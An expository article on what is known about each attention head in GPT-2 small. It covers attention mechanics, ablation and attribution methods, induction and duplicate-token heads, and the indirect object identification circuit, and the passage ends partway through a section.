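# The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and what is known about each

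## Attention heads and what it means to know their function

GPT-2 small is a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in February 2019. Given English text, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The model has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each, and only these 144 heads move information between places in the text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained neural network into algorithms that a person can follow, have tried to work out what each head does. L10H7 means layer 10, head 7, counting both from 0, so the heads run from L0H0 to L11H11.

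### The model in numbers

The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257, and can take in up to 1,024 of them at once. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained four models of increasing size. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers and a width of 768. They reported that it had 117 million parameters, and OpenAI later corrected the count to 124 million, which is why some older texts call it "117M".

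The width is the length of the residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers that the model keeps at every token position. It begins as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position. In each layer, the attention heads read the stream and add their outputs to it, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) does the same. The MLP has 3,072 artificial neurons and processes each position separately. Components can only add to the stream, so a later one must add the negative of an earlier one's contribution to erase it. Before any component reads the vector, a step called LayerNorm rescales it to a standard size. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the 768 numbers into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each possible next token. Tokens with higher logits have higher probabilities.

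Every head works in a smaller space of 64 dimensions. It has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs, each with 768 × 64 = 49,152 numbers. That makes 196,608 weights per head, excluding a few bias terms. The 144 heads together have about 28.3 million weights, a little less than a quarter of the model, and the MLPs have twice as many. Standard code stacks the results of a layer's twelve heads and multiplies them by one large output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is equivalent to running each head alone and summing the outputs. Heads in the same layer do not interact, so it makes sense to ask what any one of them does.

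### One head, step by step

This example uses a three-token text, "Ann met Bob", and a head with 4 dimensions instead of 64. All the numbers are invented.

At each position, the head multiplies the residual stream by three of its matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 4 numbers. The queries and keys determine where the head attends. Suppose the query at "Bob" is (2, 0, 2, 0), and the keys are (1, 3, 0, 0) at "Ann", (2, 0, 1, 1) at "met" and (0, 1, 0, 2) at "Bob" itself. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the products, which gives 2, 6 and 0. It then divides these by the square root of its dimension (2 here, 8 in GPT-2 small) to get scores of 1, 3 and 0.

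The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score, which gives 2.72, 20.09 and 1.00, and divides each result by their total. The weights are 0.114 for "Ann", 0.844 for "met" and 0.042 for "Bob", so the head at "Bob" is said to attend mostly to "met". The weights for every pair of positions make up the head's attention pattern. In GPT-2, a head cannot attend to later tokens, so at "Ann" it can attend only to "Ann", with weight 1.

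If the values, which carry the content, are (1, 0, 0, 0) at "Ann", (0, 2, 0, 0) at "met" and (0, 0, 1, 0) at "Bob", their average under the three weights is (0.114, 1.688, 0.042, 0), which comes almost entirely from "met". The output matrix maps this short vector back to the full width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at "Bob", where later components can read information from "met".

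A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it cannot attend to nothing. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes a start-of-text marker as a resting position, where a head puts its weight when it is in effect switched off. OpenAI trained GPT-2 without this marker, but researchers often add one when they run the model because it tends to behave more steadily that way. Heavy attention to the first token therefore seldom indicates much about a head's function.

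### Where a head attends and what it writes

Q, K, V and O stand for the head's query, key, value and output matrices. Q and K affect the head's output only through the product QKᵀ, and V and O only through OVᵀ. Each product is a 768 × 768 matrix. The QK circuit, QKᵀ, takes the residual stream at two positions and returns a score for how strongly one attends to the other. The OV circuit, OVᵀ, takes the stream at the attended position and returns the vector that the head writes. In the example, doubling the value at "met" would double what reaches "Bob" from there and leave the attention weight at 0.844. Because both products pass through only 64 dimensions, a head reads from and writes to a small part of the stream.

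Because of this separation, the later token affects how much the head attends to an earlier one, but not what the head writes once it attends there. This leads to errors, which Elhage and colleagues found in very small transformers. A head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The separation also makes the head easier to analyze. Researchers can record the attention pattern on a text and hold it fixed, and the rest of the head's computation is then linear, apart from the rescaling by LayerNorm.

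Heads in different layers affect one another through the residual stream in three ways. In Q-composition, an earlier component's output changes a later head's query, which affects where that head attends from a given position. In K-composition, the earlier output changes the keys, which affects which positions attract attention. In V-composition, the earlier output changes the values, which affects the content that the later head moves. Nanda's glossary illustrates all three with the phrase "The Eiffel Tower is located in". The word "located" can shape the query at "in" so that the head attends to places (Q-composition). Earlier layers can mark "Tower" as the end of a proper name, which can make it a target for attention (K-composition). The head can also move the information "is in Paris", which earlier layers have attached to "Tower" (V-composition). Induction heads, which continue a sequence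 that has occurred earlier in the text, depend on K-composition with a head in an earlier layer.

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) shows algebraically that the query and key channels coexist in every such pair, as separate terms of the same attention score. A head's four matrices therefore only partly explain its function, because what it does on a given text also depends on what other components have already written to the residual stream.

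### Removing a head and tracing its output

To find out whether a head matters, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its output with something uninformative and compare the model's predictions with and without the change. The results depend on the replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, note that researchers use a wide range of replacements and have no consensus on which is best.

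Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value. If a head writes roughly the same vector on every text, later layers may depend on that constant, and deleting it then does damage unrelated to the information the head carries. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference texts. They studied the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their reference texts used the same sentence frames with three unrelated names. If a head's output encodes both that a name belongs here and that the name is Mary, averaging keeps the first piece of information, which is the same in every reference text, and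 removes the second.

The size of an ablation effect depends on what replaces the head's output and, under mean ablation, on the texts used to compute the mean. A small effect may also understate a head's role, because other heads can compensate for its loss. Wang and colleagues found heads that take over copying a name only after the heads that usually do it are ablated.

Direct logit attribution measures how much each head contributes directly to the output, without removing any heads. The final residual stream is the sum of all the components' outputs, and the unembedding is linear, so each logit splits into one contribution per component. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, works through an IOI sentence ending "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35. The difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" about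 15 times as probable, at 70% against 4.5%, and direct logit attribution shows how much of the 2.74 each head supplied. LayerNorm divides the stream by its overall size just before the unembedding, so the split is exact only if that divisor stays fixed. A larger limitation is that the method counts only a head's direct effect on the logits, so a head in layer 3 that affects the output only by changing where a head in layer 9 attends may score close to zero.

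### Why this model, and why a complete list

GPT-2 small was available to researchers from the start. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI released it for them to experiment with and held back the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 over fears of misuse. It is still easy to get, and Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page recorded about ten million downloads in one month of 2026. It also takes little compute to study. Wang's 2026 map, which scores every possible connection among heads and neurons, takes 15 seconds to compute for GPT-2 small on one consumer graphics card, compared with 11 minutes for a model of 6.9 billion parameters.

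The stronger reason to study GPT-2 small is now probably that so much is already known about it. Researchers need cases with known answers to test a new method, and GPT-2 small has more of them than almost any other language model. Wang's map, for instance, had to recover the known induction heads before its other findings deserved much trust. However, a result about this model may not hold for a larger one. Some researchers accept that limitation on principle. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda described the core of the field as taking one trained model and understanding it, even if that takes a great deal of time and effort.

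The argument for a complete list comes from safety. Nanda's glossary defines enumerative safety as the idea that people could understand every feature in a model and check them all for undesirable behaviour such as deception. Nanda calls the idea ambitious. An incomplete list would be much less useful for this purpose, because the undesirable behaviour might be in the part left out. A complete account of the 144 heads in a small and obsolete model would be a modest test of whether such a list is possible, and it would still leave out the MLPs.

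To say whether a head is understood, we first have to decide what counts as understanding. Elhage and colleagues faced this question with one-layer transformers without MLPs, which they could rewrite exactly as tables of how each token affects the next prediction. This left no mystery about the algorithm, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table for one head has some 2.5 billion entries, far more than anyone can keep in mind. People therefore want a summary, which leaves out some of what the head does.

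### Four standards for a known function

Claims about what a head does rest on at least four kinds of evidence, and a claim can be supported by one kind but not another. An invented head, L5H12, can illustrate this. No real head has that number.

Suppose a researcher runs the model on some test text and finds that L5H12 puts 80% of its attention on the token just before the current one. The researcher can then give the head a pattern label, "previous-token head". This label describes how the QK circuit behaves on that text, but not what the head writes when it attends there or whether any later component uses that output. The label also depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses, which could be 80% or 40%.

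Next the researcher mean-ablates L5H12 on IOI sentences, and the gap between "Mary" and "John" does not change. The previous-token head therefore has no role in this task, which is consistent with its label, since the label describes only an attention pattern. Suppose that on another set of prompts, city names cut off after "San" or "Los", removing the head halves the model's lead for the right completion. That would be causal evidence that the head has a role in that task, but it would leave open what the head does elsewhere. Wang and colleagues built their IOI sentences from 15 templates, a hundred first names and a short list of places and objects, which cover a tiny fraction of what the model processes in ordinary text. They also found induction heads contributing to the task in an unexpected way, and warned that a component's main function does not always account for everything it does.

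A feature label is based on a head's activity on large amounts of ordinary text. It relies on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and people interpret it by reading the passages on which it is active. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) took the ten features most strongly associated with each head and looked for a common theme. If seven of L5H12's ten features concerned the second halves of place names and three concerned legal phrases, its label would mention both. They called the procedure a rough heuristic. Ten is a small number of features, the ranking is imperfect, and a prominent role can hide a fainter one. The label also describes what accompanies the head's output, and an intervention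 is needed to learn how much the model's predictions depend on that output.

The most demanding standard is a general account, meaning an explanation precise enough to replace the head and a measurement of how much of the head's effect on ordinary text it reproduces. For example, if removing L5H12 raised the model's average prediction error by 0.010, and a substitute that only copies the previous token when the previous and current tokens form a name reduced that increase to 0.006, the account would explain 40% of the effect. The other 60% could be further roles, or the same role described too crudely. Even an account that scored 95% could miss something important, because an average over ordinary text gives very little weight to something the head does once in a million tokens, and such rare behaviour may be exactly what matters for enumerative safety.

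### Polysemantic heads

A head is polysemantic if it does several unrelated things, depending on the input, and monosemantic if it does only one. Kissane and colleagues estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic. They acknowledged that their evidence is better at ruling out a single role than confirming one. If a head's features show two plainly unrelated themes, it has more than one role, but a single theme is only weak evidence of a single role, because lower-ranked features may reveal others.

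How many heads count as polysemantic also depends on how finely one divides behaviours. A head might make "4" more likely after "3", "April" after "March" and "Tuesday" after "Monday". It has one role if described as writing the next item in a series, but three if its behaviours are sorted by subject into arithmetic, months and weekdays. Ablation cannot settle which count is right, because it measures the size of an effect, and the effects would be the same under either description. Examining the mechanism can help. If the same directions in the OV circuit turn "3" into "4" and "March" into "April", there is good reason to count one role. If the directions are separate, the two behaviours may have only an English description in common. L5H12 would be a harder case, because place names and legal phrases might both be examples of completing a fixed expression.

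The opposite difficulty is that a behaviour can be spread across several heads, each writing part of a signal that is meaningful only as a sum. This possibility is called attention head superposition. A head-by-head reading such as that of Kissane and colleagues leaves out these cases because it deliberately selects features that depend mostly on one head.

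## Tests of where heads attend

Attention patterns are the easiest evidence to collect about a head, since recording them requires no change to the model. Many of the familiar names for heads in GPT-2 small describe patterns found by testing where the heads attend.

In early work, Jesse Vig and Yonatan Belinkov (2019) averaged GPT-2's attention over a large body of ordinary text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) describes the 2019 study as focusing on how average attention relates to syntax, grammatical dependencies (such as the link between a verb and its subject), distance and depth. Such an average can easily hide how a head responds to repetition. The tests that produced today's labels mostly use artificial text, in which the researcher controls exactly what repeats.

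### Scores on a repeated block

The test in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) draws 50 tokens at random and appends an exact copy, which gives 100 tokens at positions 0 to 99. Because the tokens are random, repetition is the only regularity in the text. If "river" is at position 12 and "tax" at 13, they appear again at positions 62 and 63, so a model that uses the repetition should predict "tax" as the next token when it reaches position 62.

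The table shows where a perfect head of each type attends from position 62. A(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j, and T is the length of the block, here 50.

| Type of head | Attends from 62 to | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 61 | average of A(i, i − 1) over the text |
| Duplicate-token | 12, the earlier "river" | average of A(i, i − T) over the second copy |
| Induction | 13, the token after the earlier "river" | average of A(i, i − T + 1) over the second copy |
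| Identity | 62, its own position | average of A(i, i) over the text |

For the induction head, the position is 62 − 50 + 1 = 13. The score averages this weight over the 49 positions from 50 to 98, since position 99 has no token after it to predict. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over every position it can attend to scores about 0.014. Different attention patterns can produce the same score in between. A head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the right position in 30 cases and 0.2 in the other 19 scores 0.63, and so does a head that puts 0.63 there every time.

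GPT-2 small predicts repeated text very well. Wang gave it random blocks of 128 tokens, each followed by a copy, and measured its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the correct next token. The loss averaged 12.61 in the first copy. This is worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability, presumably because its predictions favor English text. In the second copy the loss fell to 0.21, which corresponds to a probability of about 81% for each correct token.

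*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports scores for individual heads on 128 sequences, each a random block of 100 tokens followed by its copy. Five heads had induction scores far above the rest: L5H1 (0.936), L5H5 (0.927), L6H9 (0.925), L7H10 (0.914) and L7H2 (0.849). The best previous-token head was L4H11, which put 98.8% of its attention on the preceding token, followed by L3H7 at 53.3%. L0H5 (0.703) and L3H0 (0.660) had the highest duplicate-token scores, and L0H1 was third at 0.133.

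Wang found the same top five induction heads with 128-token blocks, so they don't simply attend a fixed distance back. A head that always attended 49 positions back would get a perfect induction score on a 50-token block without matching any tokens, but it would fail on blocks of 100 or 128.

### The two steps of induction

An induction head cannot locate the position it should attend to on its own. Its query at position 62 depends on "river", but the position it should attend to contains "tax". If it only matched the current token against earlier ones, it would attend to the earlier "river" at position 12, as a duplicate-token head does.

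A previous-token head in an earlier layer solves the problem by attending from position 13 to position 12 and writing information about "river" into the residual stream at position 13, in directions separate from those that hold "tax". In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from this information, which is called K-composition, so the key at position 13 matches the query from position 62. The induction head then attends from position 62 to position 13, and its OV circuit copies "tax" to position 62, raising the logit for "tax".

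The most direct test of the mechanism used much smaller models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, who studied two-layer transformers with attention heads but no MLPs. Scherlis replaced a head's attention with an idealized pattern and measured how much of the loss increase from ablating the head this avoided. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and also matching pairs of tokens recovered another 10%. The previous-token label therefore described almost completely where that head attended, but the induction head did more than its label describes. In GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues found that L5H1 favours longer matches.

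L4H11 is the obvious candidate for the first step in GPT-2 small, since it is the purest previous-token head and is in an earlier layer than all five leading induction heads. The weights support this, as L4H11 has the strongest key-side connection to each of the five in Wang's map. Yamagiwa and colleagues used a different measure of overlap between weights and found strong key-side connections to induction heads from both L4H11 and L5H6, although L5H6 can only affect heads in layer 6 or later.

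When Wang mean-ablated L4H11 alone, the drop in loss between the first and second copies of a repeated sequence shrank by only 1.9%. Other previous-token heads may supply much the same information. L4H11 probably takes part in induction, but the model can do almost all of it without that head.

### What positional embeddings contribute

A previous-token head must attend one position back whatever the tokens are, so it needs information about position. The residual stream starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, which *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) writes as separate terms.

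If we ignore LayerNorm, the attention score of a head in layer 0 is the sum of four terms. One depends on the tokens at the query and key positions, one depends on the two positions themselves, and two each depend on one token and one position. In a pure previous-token head, the position-only term would be largest when the key is one place before the query, and the other terms would have little effect.

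The ten highest-scoring previous-token heads are harder to explain because they are all in layers 2 to 6. In Wang's map, heads in layers 1 and 2 read the positional embeddings more strongly than chance, while almost all other heads, including those in layer 0, read them less strongly than chance. L2H2, L2H5 and L2H9 may therefore use the embeddings directly. L4H11 and the rest of the ten more likely read position in a form that earlier layers have rewritten, which a comparison with the original embeddings would miss.

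A deletion experiment gives some support to this idea. Wang took the ten directions of the residual stream that GPT-2 small's heads and embeddings share most, and chose the two with the most positional content relative to token content. Deleting these two at the input of every layer removed 92.3% of the gain from repetition, while deleting two random directions removed 0.2%. Deleting the two main directions of the positional embeddings removed only 31.3%, so induction evidently depends on positional information that those directions do not capture. The deletion affects every component at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the contribution of previous-token heads. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6, which shows some general damage.

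Position also helps explain why so many heads attend mostly to the first token. Each head adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) compares this bias with the keys that positional information produces in layers 4 to 11. In most heads, the first position's key points in nearly the same direction as the bias, while the keys of other positions tend to point away from the bias, so heads favor the first token by default.

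### How many heads of each type

Three studies from 2026 report 5, 6 and 16 induction heads in the same model. Their measurements are compatible, and the counts differ mostly because the studies used different rules for counting. The next table applies four cutoffs to the scores that Yamagiwa and colleagues published. They listed only the top ten heads for each score, so the count at the lowest cutoff is a minimum in two of the columns.

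| Score above | Previous-token heads | Duplicate-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.3 | at least 10 | 2 | at least 10 |

Yamagiwa and colleagues took the top ten heads on each score, rather than using a cutoff, and labelled those that did not already have a label from the study of the IOI task by Wang and colleagues. This gave ten previous-token heads, three of which already had that label, and six induction heads. The other four heads in the induction top ten (L9H6, L9H9, L10H1 and L10H7) kept their labels for other roles in IOI. L10H7, for example, had an induction score of 0.367. The count of six therefore depends on the choices to stop at ten and to give each head only one label.

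Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, counted 11 previous-token heads in layers 2 to 6 and 16 induction heads in layers 5 to 11. Balogh identified induction heads using 50 trials with random repeated sequences, and previous-token heads by measuring attention along the diagonal of the pattern, but reported no cutoff for either count. The tenth-highest induction score in the table's data is 0.367, so a count of 16 implies a cutoff below 0.367 unless Balogh's scores differ a lot from the table's.

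Wang took the five top-scoring induction heads in every model, including one with 2.8 billion parameters. That number happens to fit GPT-2 small well, because the fifth head scores 0.849 and the sixth 0.474, by far the widest gap between consecutive heads in the top ten.

Even an automatic rule depends on chosen thresholds. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* sorts the heads by score, cuts at the bend in the curve, excludes heads that score below 0.1 and then restores any that score above 0.3. This rule would count at least ten induction heads if applied to the scores of Yamagiwa and colleagues.

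On this test, five heads in GPT-2 small attend to the induction position nearly all the time, and a larger number do so less than half the time. The contrast is sharper among previous-token heads, where only L4H11 attends almost exclusively to the preceding token. The other nine on the list put between a third and just over half of their attention there.

### L0H10 and L0H5

The choice of text can matter as much as the cutoff. In their work on IOI, Wang and colleagues labeled L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0 as duplicate-token heads. When they tested the labels on random repeated tokens, L0H1 and L3H0 were among the three highest scorers, but L0H10 had no noticeable score. On ordinary web text, they found that L0H10 mostly attends to the current token, but switches to an earlier occurrence when the current token is a repeated name.

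Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced L0H10 in the list with L0H5, which had the highest duplicate-token score. Both lists can be right, because random tokens include few names and so reveal little about how L0H10 responds to the repeated name in every IOI sentence. L0H5's score shows that it responds to repeated tokens of many kinds, but is not evidence that it affects the IOI answer.

### Membership testing

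Balogh studied repetition more closely and proposed that some heads behave like Bloom filters. Burton Bloom described this data structure in 1970 as a compact way to test whether an item belongs to a set. It consists of an array of m bits, all initially 0, and k hash functions that each map an item to one of the bits. Adding an item sets its k bits to 1, and an item passes the test if all its k bits are 1. Members always pass, but a non-member also passes if other items have set all its bits, which happens more often as the array fills. After n items have been added, the probability that a non-member passes is roughly (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

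Balogh wrote 100 sentence triplets to test for this behaviour. One sentence in each triplet repeats a word, as in "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". Another has the same structure but repeats no content word, and the third replaces the second "doctor" with a synonym, "physician". A head's selectivity is its average attention from a repeated word to that word's earlier occurrence, divided by its average attention from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position. A head qualified if its selectivity was above 3, its average attention to repeats was above 0.05, and it missed fewer than 10% of repeated words. A repeated word counted as missed if its earlier occurrence got less than 0.01 of the head's attention.

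Four heads qualified, with selectivities from 51 to 146. The next-highest head reached 2.7, so the exact cutoff made no difference. A randomly initialized model had no such heads. The result also held on 761 passages from Wikipedia, where the four heads had selectivities between 15 and 54 and heads from the same layers averaged 0.6. The four heads responded to repeated nouns, verbs and adjectives as well as names.

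If a head works like a Bloom filter, it should make more errors as the number of distinct tokens in the context grows. An earlier version of the experiment lengthened the text as it added distinct tokens, so either change could have caused an increase in errors. In the controlled version, Balogh fixed the length at 200 tokens, varied the number of distinct tokens in the prefix and padded the rest. He then presented tokens that had not occurred before and counted an error when a head put more than 0.1 of its attention on the prefix.

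| Head | Selectivity | Response to a synonym, relative to a repeat | Errors with 5 different tokens | With 20 | With 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 146 | 8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| L0H5 | 74 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| L1H11 | 53 | 29% | 62.7% | 97.3% | 100% |
| L3H0 | 51 | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

L0H1 and L0H5 hardly ever erred. L1H11's error rate rose with the number of different tokens and reached 100% by 50. L3H0 and three comparison heads (L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10) erred every time, even with five tokens. Balogh concluded that text length had caused L3H0's earlier error curve, and reclassified the head as one that attends to the whole prefix. This left three membership-testing heads, all in layers 0 and 1.

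The control was a good idea and exposed a flaw in the original experiment, but the new label for L3H0 is less convincing. If L3H0 spread its attention over the whole prefix, a random earlier position in a ten-word sentence would receive about a tenth of it, but Balogh measured 0.005. Another reason for doubt is that all three comparison heads are induction heads. When a token is new, an induction head has nothing to match and tends to attend to the first position, which the test counts as an error because it is part of the prefix. L3H0 may well attend to the first position too.

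Other measurements also support the older label. Wang et al. and Yamagiwa et al. both ranked L3H0 among the top three duplicate-token heads on random tokens, but Balogh ranked it 50th. Nobody has reconciled these results.

The scores from random text suggest that L0H1 and L0H5 err so little because they attend to the current token by default and move some or most of their weight to an earlier occurrence if one exists. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that L0H5 puts 0.639 of its attention on the current token, averaged over both copies, and 0.703 on the earlier occurrence in the second copy. That leaves at most 0.297 for the current token in the second copy. To reach the overall average, L0H5 must put at least 0.98 on the current token in the first copy, where nearly every token is new. The same calculation gives at least 0.97 for L0H1. For L3H0 it gives at most 0.33, which leaves at least 0.67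 for earlier positions in the first copy, so L3H0 would fail the error test whether or not it recognizes repeats.

### Is it a Bloom filter?

The case for a Bloom filter in the strict sense rests on L1H11. Balogh fitted the formula to the head's error rates and reported a perfect fit, with m of about 5 bits and k of 0.86. These values give an error rate of (1 − e^(−0.86))^0.86, or 62%, for five tokens and 97% for twenty, both very close to the measurements. But the experiment used only five context sizes, and the error rate was 100% at three of them. With two informative points and two adjustable parameters, almost any rising curve that levels off would fit as well. The fitted k also implies less than one hash function. Balogh acknowledged that a formal comparison of models has little power with five points.

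A deeper problem with the analogy is that an attention head has no shared array of bits to fill up. A Bloom filter makes mistakes because all its items share one such array, while a head compares the query with a separate key for every position. Balogh found it notable that L0H1 and L0H5 perform far better at 180 tokens than a 64-bit filter could, which would err more than 94% of the time. That result is unsurprising if a head never compresses the context into 64 bits.

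One of Balogh's results does bear on the mechanism. In 1,284 sentences, Balogh replaced the second occurrence of a word with other words at graded distances from it in GPT-2's embedding space. For "chapter", the replacements ranged from "sections", a very close neighbour, through "trilogy" to "sulfur". Attention to the first occurrence fell smoothly with distance. For the closest neighbours it dropped to 17% of its usual level in L0H5, 44% in L0H1 and 50% in L1H11. Heads in layer 0 read the embeddings almost directly, so this is good evidence that L0H1 and L0H5 match tokens by similarity. Balogh interpreted the decline as the behaviour of a filter whose hash functions assign similar items to the same place, but any head that matches queries to keys by dot product could show the same decline.

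Balogh's study establishes that L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11 attend strongly to earlier occurrences of many kinds of words in ordinary sentences, with different tolerance for near matches. For L1H11, this depends on the text: it put 0.478 of its attention on the earlier occurrence in Balogh's sentences, but its duplicate-token score on random tokens was only 0.030. Mean ablation of the four original candidates also affected sentences without repeated words, so they do more than detect repetition. Balogh said that the evidence was behavioural and that the QK weights remained to be analysed.

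### What an attention pattern leaves open

Two heads can attend to the same position and have opposite effects. A typical induction head attends to the earlier "tax" and raises the probability of "tax". L10H7 also has a fairly high induction score, but Yamagiwa and colleagues note that it is known for copy suppression, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. The difference is in the OV circuit, which none of these scores measures. Attention scores also don't show what a duplicate-token head writes. When such a head attends from one "river" to another, the token's identity is not new information. The head might write that the word is a repeat, where it first occurred, or very little.

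A head's attention pattern also doesn't show whether anything later in the model uses what the head writes. When Wang mean-ablated the five leading induction heads together, the model kept 39% of its gain from repetition. Heads with much lower induction scores, or with other labels, must account for that 39%.

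## Interventions on single tasks

To find out what a head contributes to a prediction, researchers change its output while the model performs one narrow task. In the most thorough study of this kind in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues examined indirect object identification and traced the model's answer back through 26 heads.

Four positions in each sentence matter. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", S1 and S2 are the first and second "John" (the subject), IO is "Mary" (the indirect object), and END is the final "to", where the model predicts the next token. Performance is measured by the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus the logit of the wrong one ("John"). Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them.

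### Path patching on one sentence

Ablating a head can change the output of every later head, so the result combines the head's own effect with the effects of those changes. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this study to isolate the effect that travels from one head (the sender) to a chosen later part of the model (the receiver) without passing through any other head.

Suppose the sender is L9H9 and the receiver is the final residual stream at END, from which the model computes its logits. The method needs a second prompt with the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to".

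1. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of every head.
2. Run the John and Mary prompt again, but replace L9H9's output with its output from the second prompt. Hold every other head at the output recorded for the John and Mary prompt. Let the MLPs and LayerNorm recompute as usual.
3. Record the value that the receiver takes in this run.
4. Run the John and Mary prompt a last time with that value inserted at the receiver, and let everything after the receiver react.
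5. Compare the logit difference with the one from the untouched run.

Because the second step freezes the heads in layers 10 and 11, the swap cannot change their outputs. If the logit difference fell from 3.5 to 2.5, the direct path from L9H9 to the output would account for 1.0 of the logit difference on this prompt. Wang and colleagues averaged such changes over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

The receiver can also be the query, key or value of a later head. If L8H10 is the sender and L9H9's query is the receiver, the same steps test whether L8H10 affects where L9H9 attends. The fourth step matters more here, because L9H9 attends according to the altered query and the heads after it respond to the change.

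As with mean ablation, the swap removes only the information that differs between the prompts, here which names appear and the fact that one is repeated, so a head that signalled only that a name comes next would appear to have no effect.

### The seven classes

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back to the names. The table lists the 26 heads they found, roughly in the order in which information passes through them. S1+1 is the token after the first "John".

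| Class | Heads | Attends | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | from S1+1 to S1 | copies information about "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | from S2 to S1 | marks "John" as repeated and where it first occurred |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | from S2 to S1+1 | the same, by another route |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | from END to S2 | turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
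| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | from END to IO | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | from END to IO | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | from END to various names | mostly replaces the name movers if they are removed |

The name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads copy whatever name they attend to by taking the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, passing it through a head's OV circuit and converting the result to logits. For each name mover, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers scored 98% on the same test with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues guessed that these two heads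 hedge the model's predictions to reduce the loss from confident mistakes, and later work explained them as cases of copy suppression.

A head that copies any name it attends to could copy "John" as easily as "Mary", so something has to direct its attention to "Mary". The four S-inhibition heads do this through Q-composition. They attend from END to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and write into the residual stream at END, where the name movers compute their queries. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from all four heads to those queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads therefore inhibit attention to "John", and they lower the chance of predicting "John" mainly by changing which name the name movers copy.

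The four S-inhibition heads carry information about where the first "John" is, although they don't attend to it, so earlier heads must have brought that information to S2. Path patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads identified four of these earlier heads. L0H1 and L3H0 attend to the first "John" itself, while L5H5 and L6H9 attend to the token after it, using what L2H2 and L4H11 wrote there. In the usual account of induction, L5H5 and L6H9 would predict that the word after the first "John" comes next. Here the S-inhibition heads use their output to locate the repeated name, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

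The remaining three heads, L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9, affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues called them "fuzzy" because their attention is spread out. L5H8, for instance, puts less than 0.1 of its attention on the token after the first "John", so the evidence that it is an induction head is much weaker than for L5H5.

### Which name to avoid

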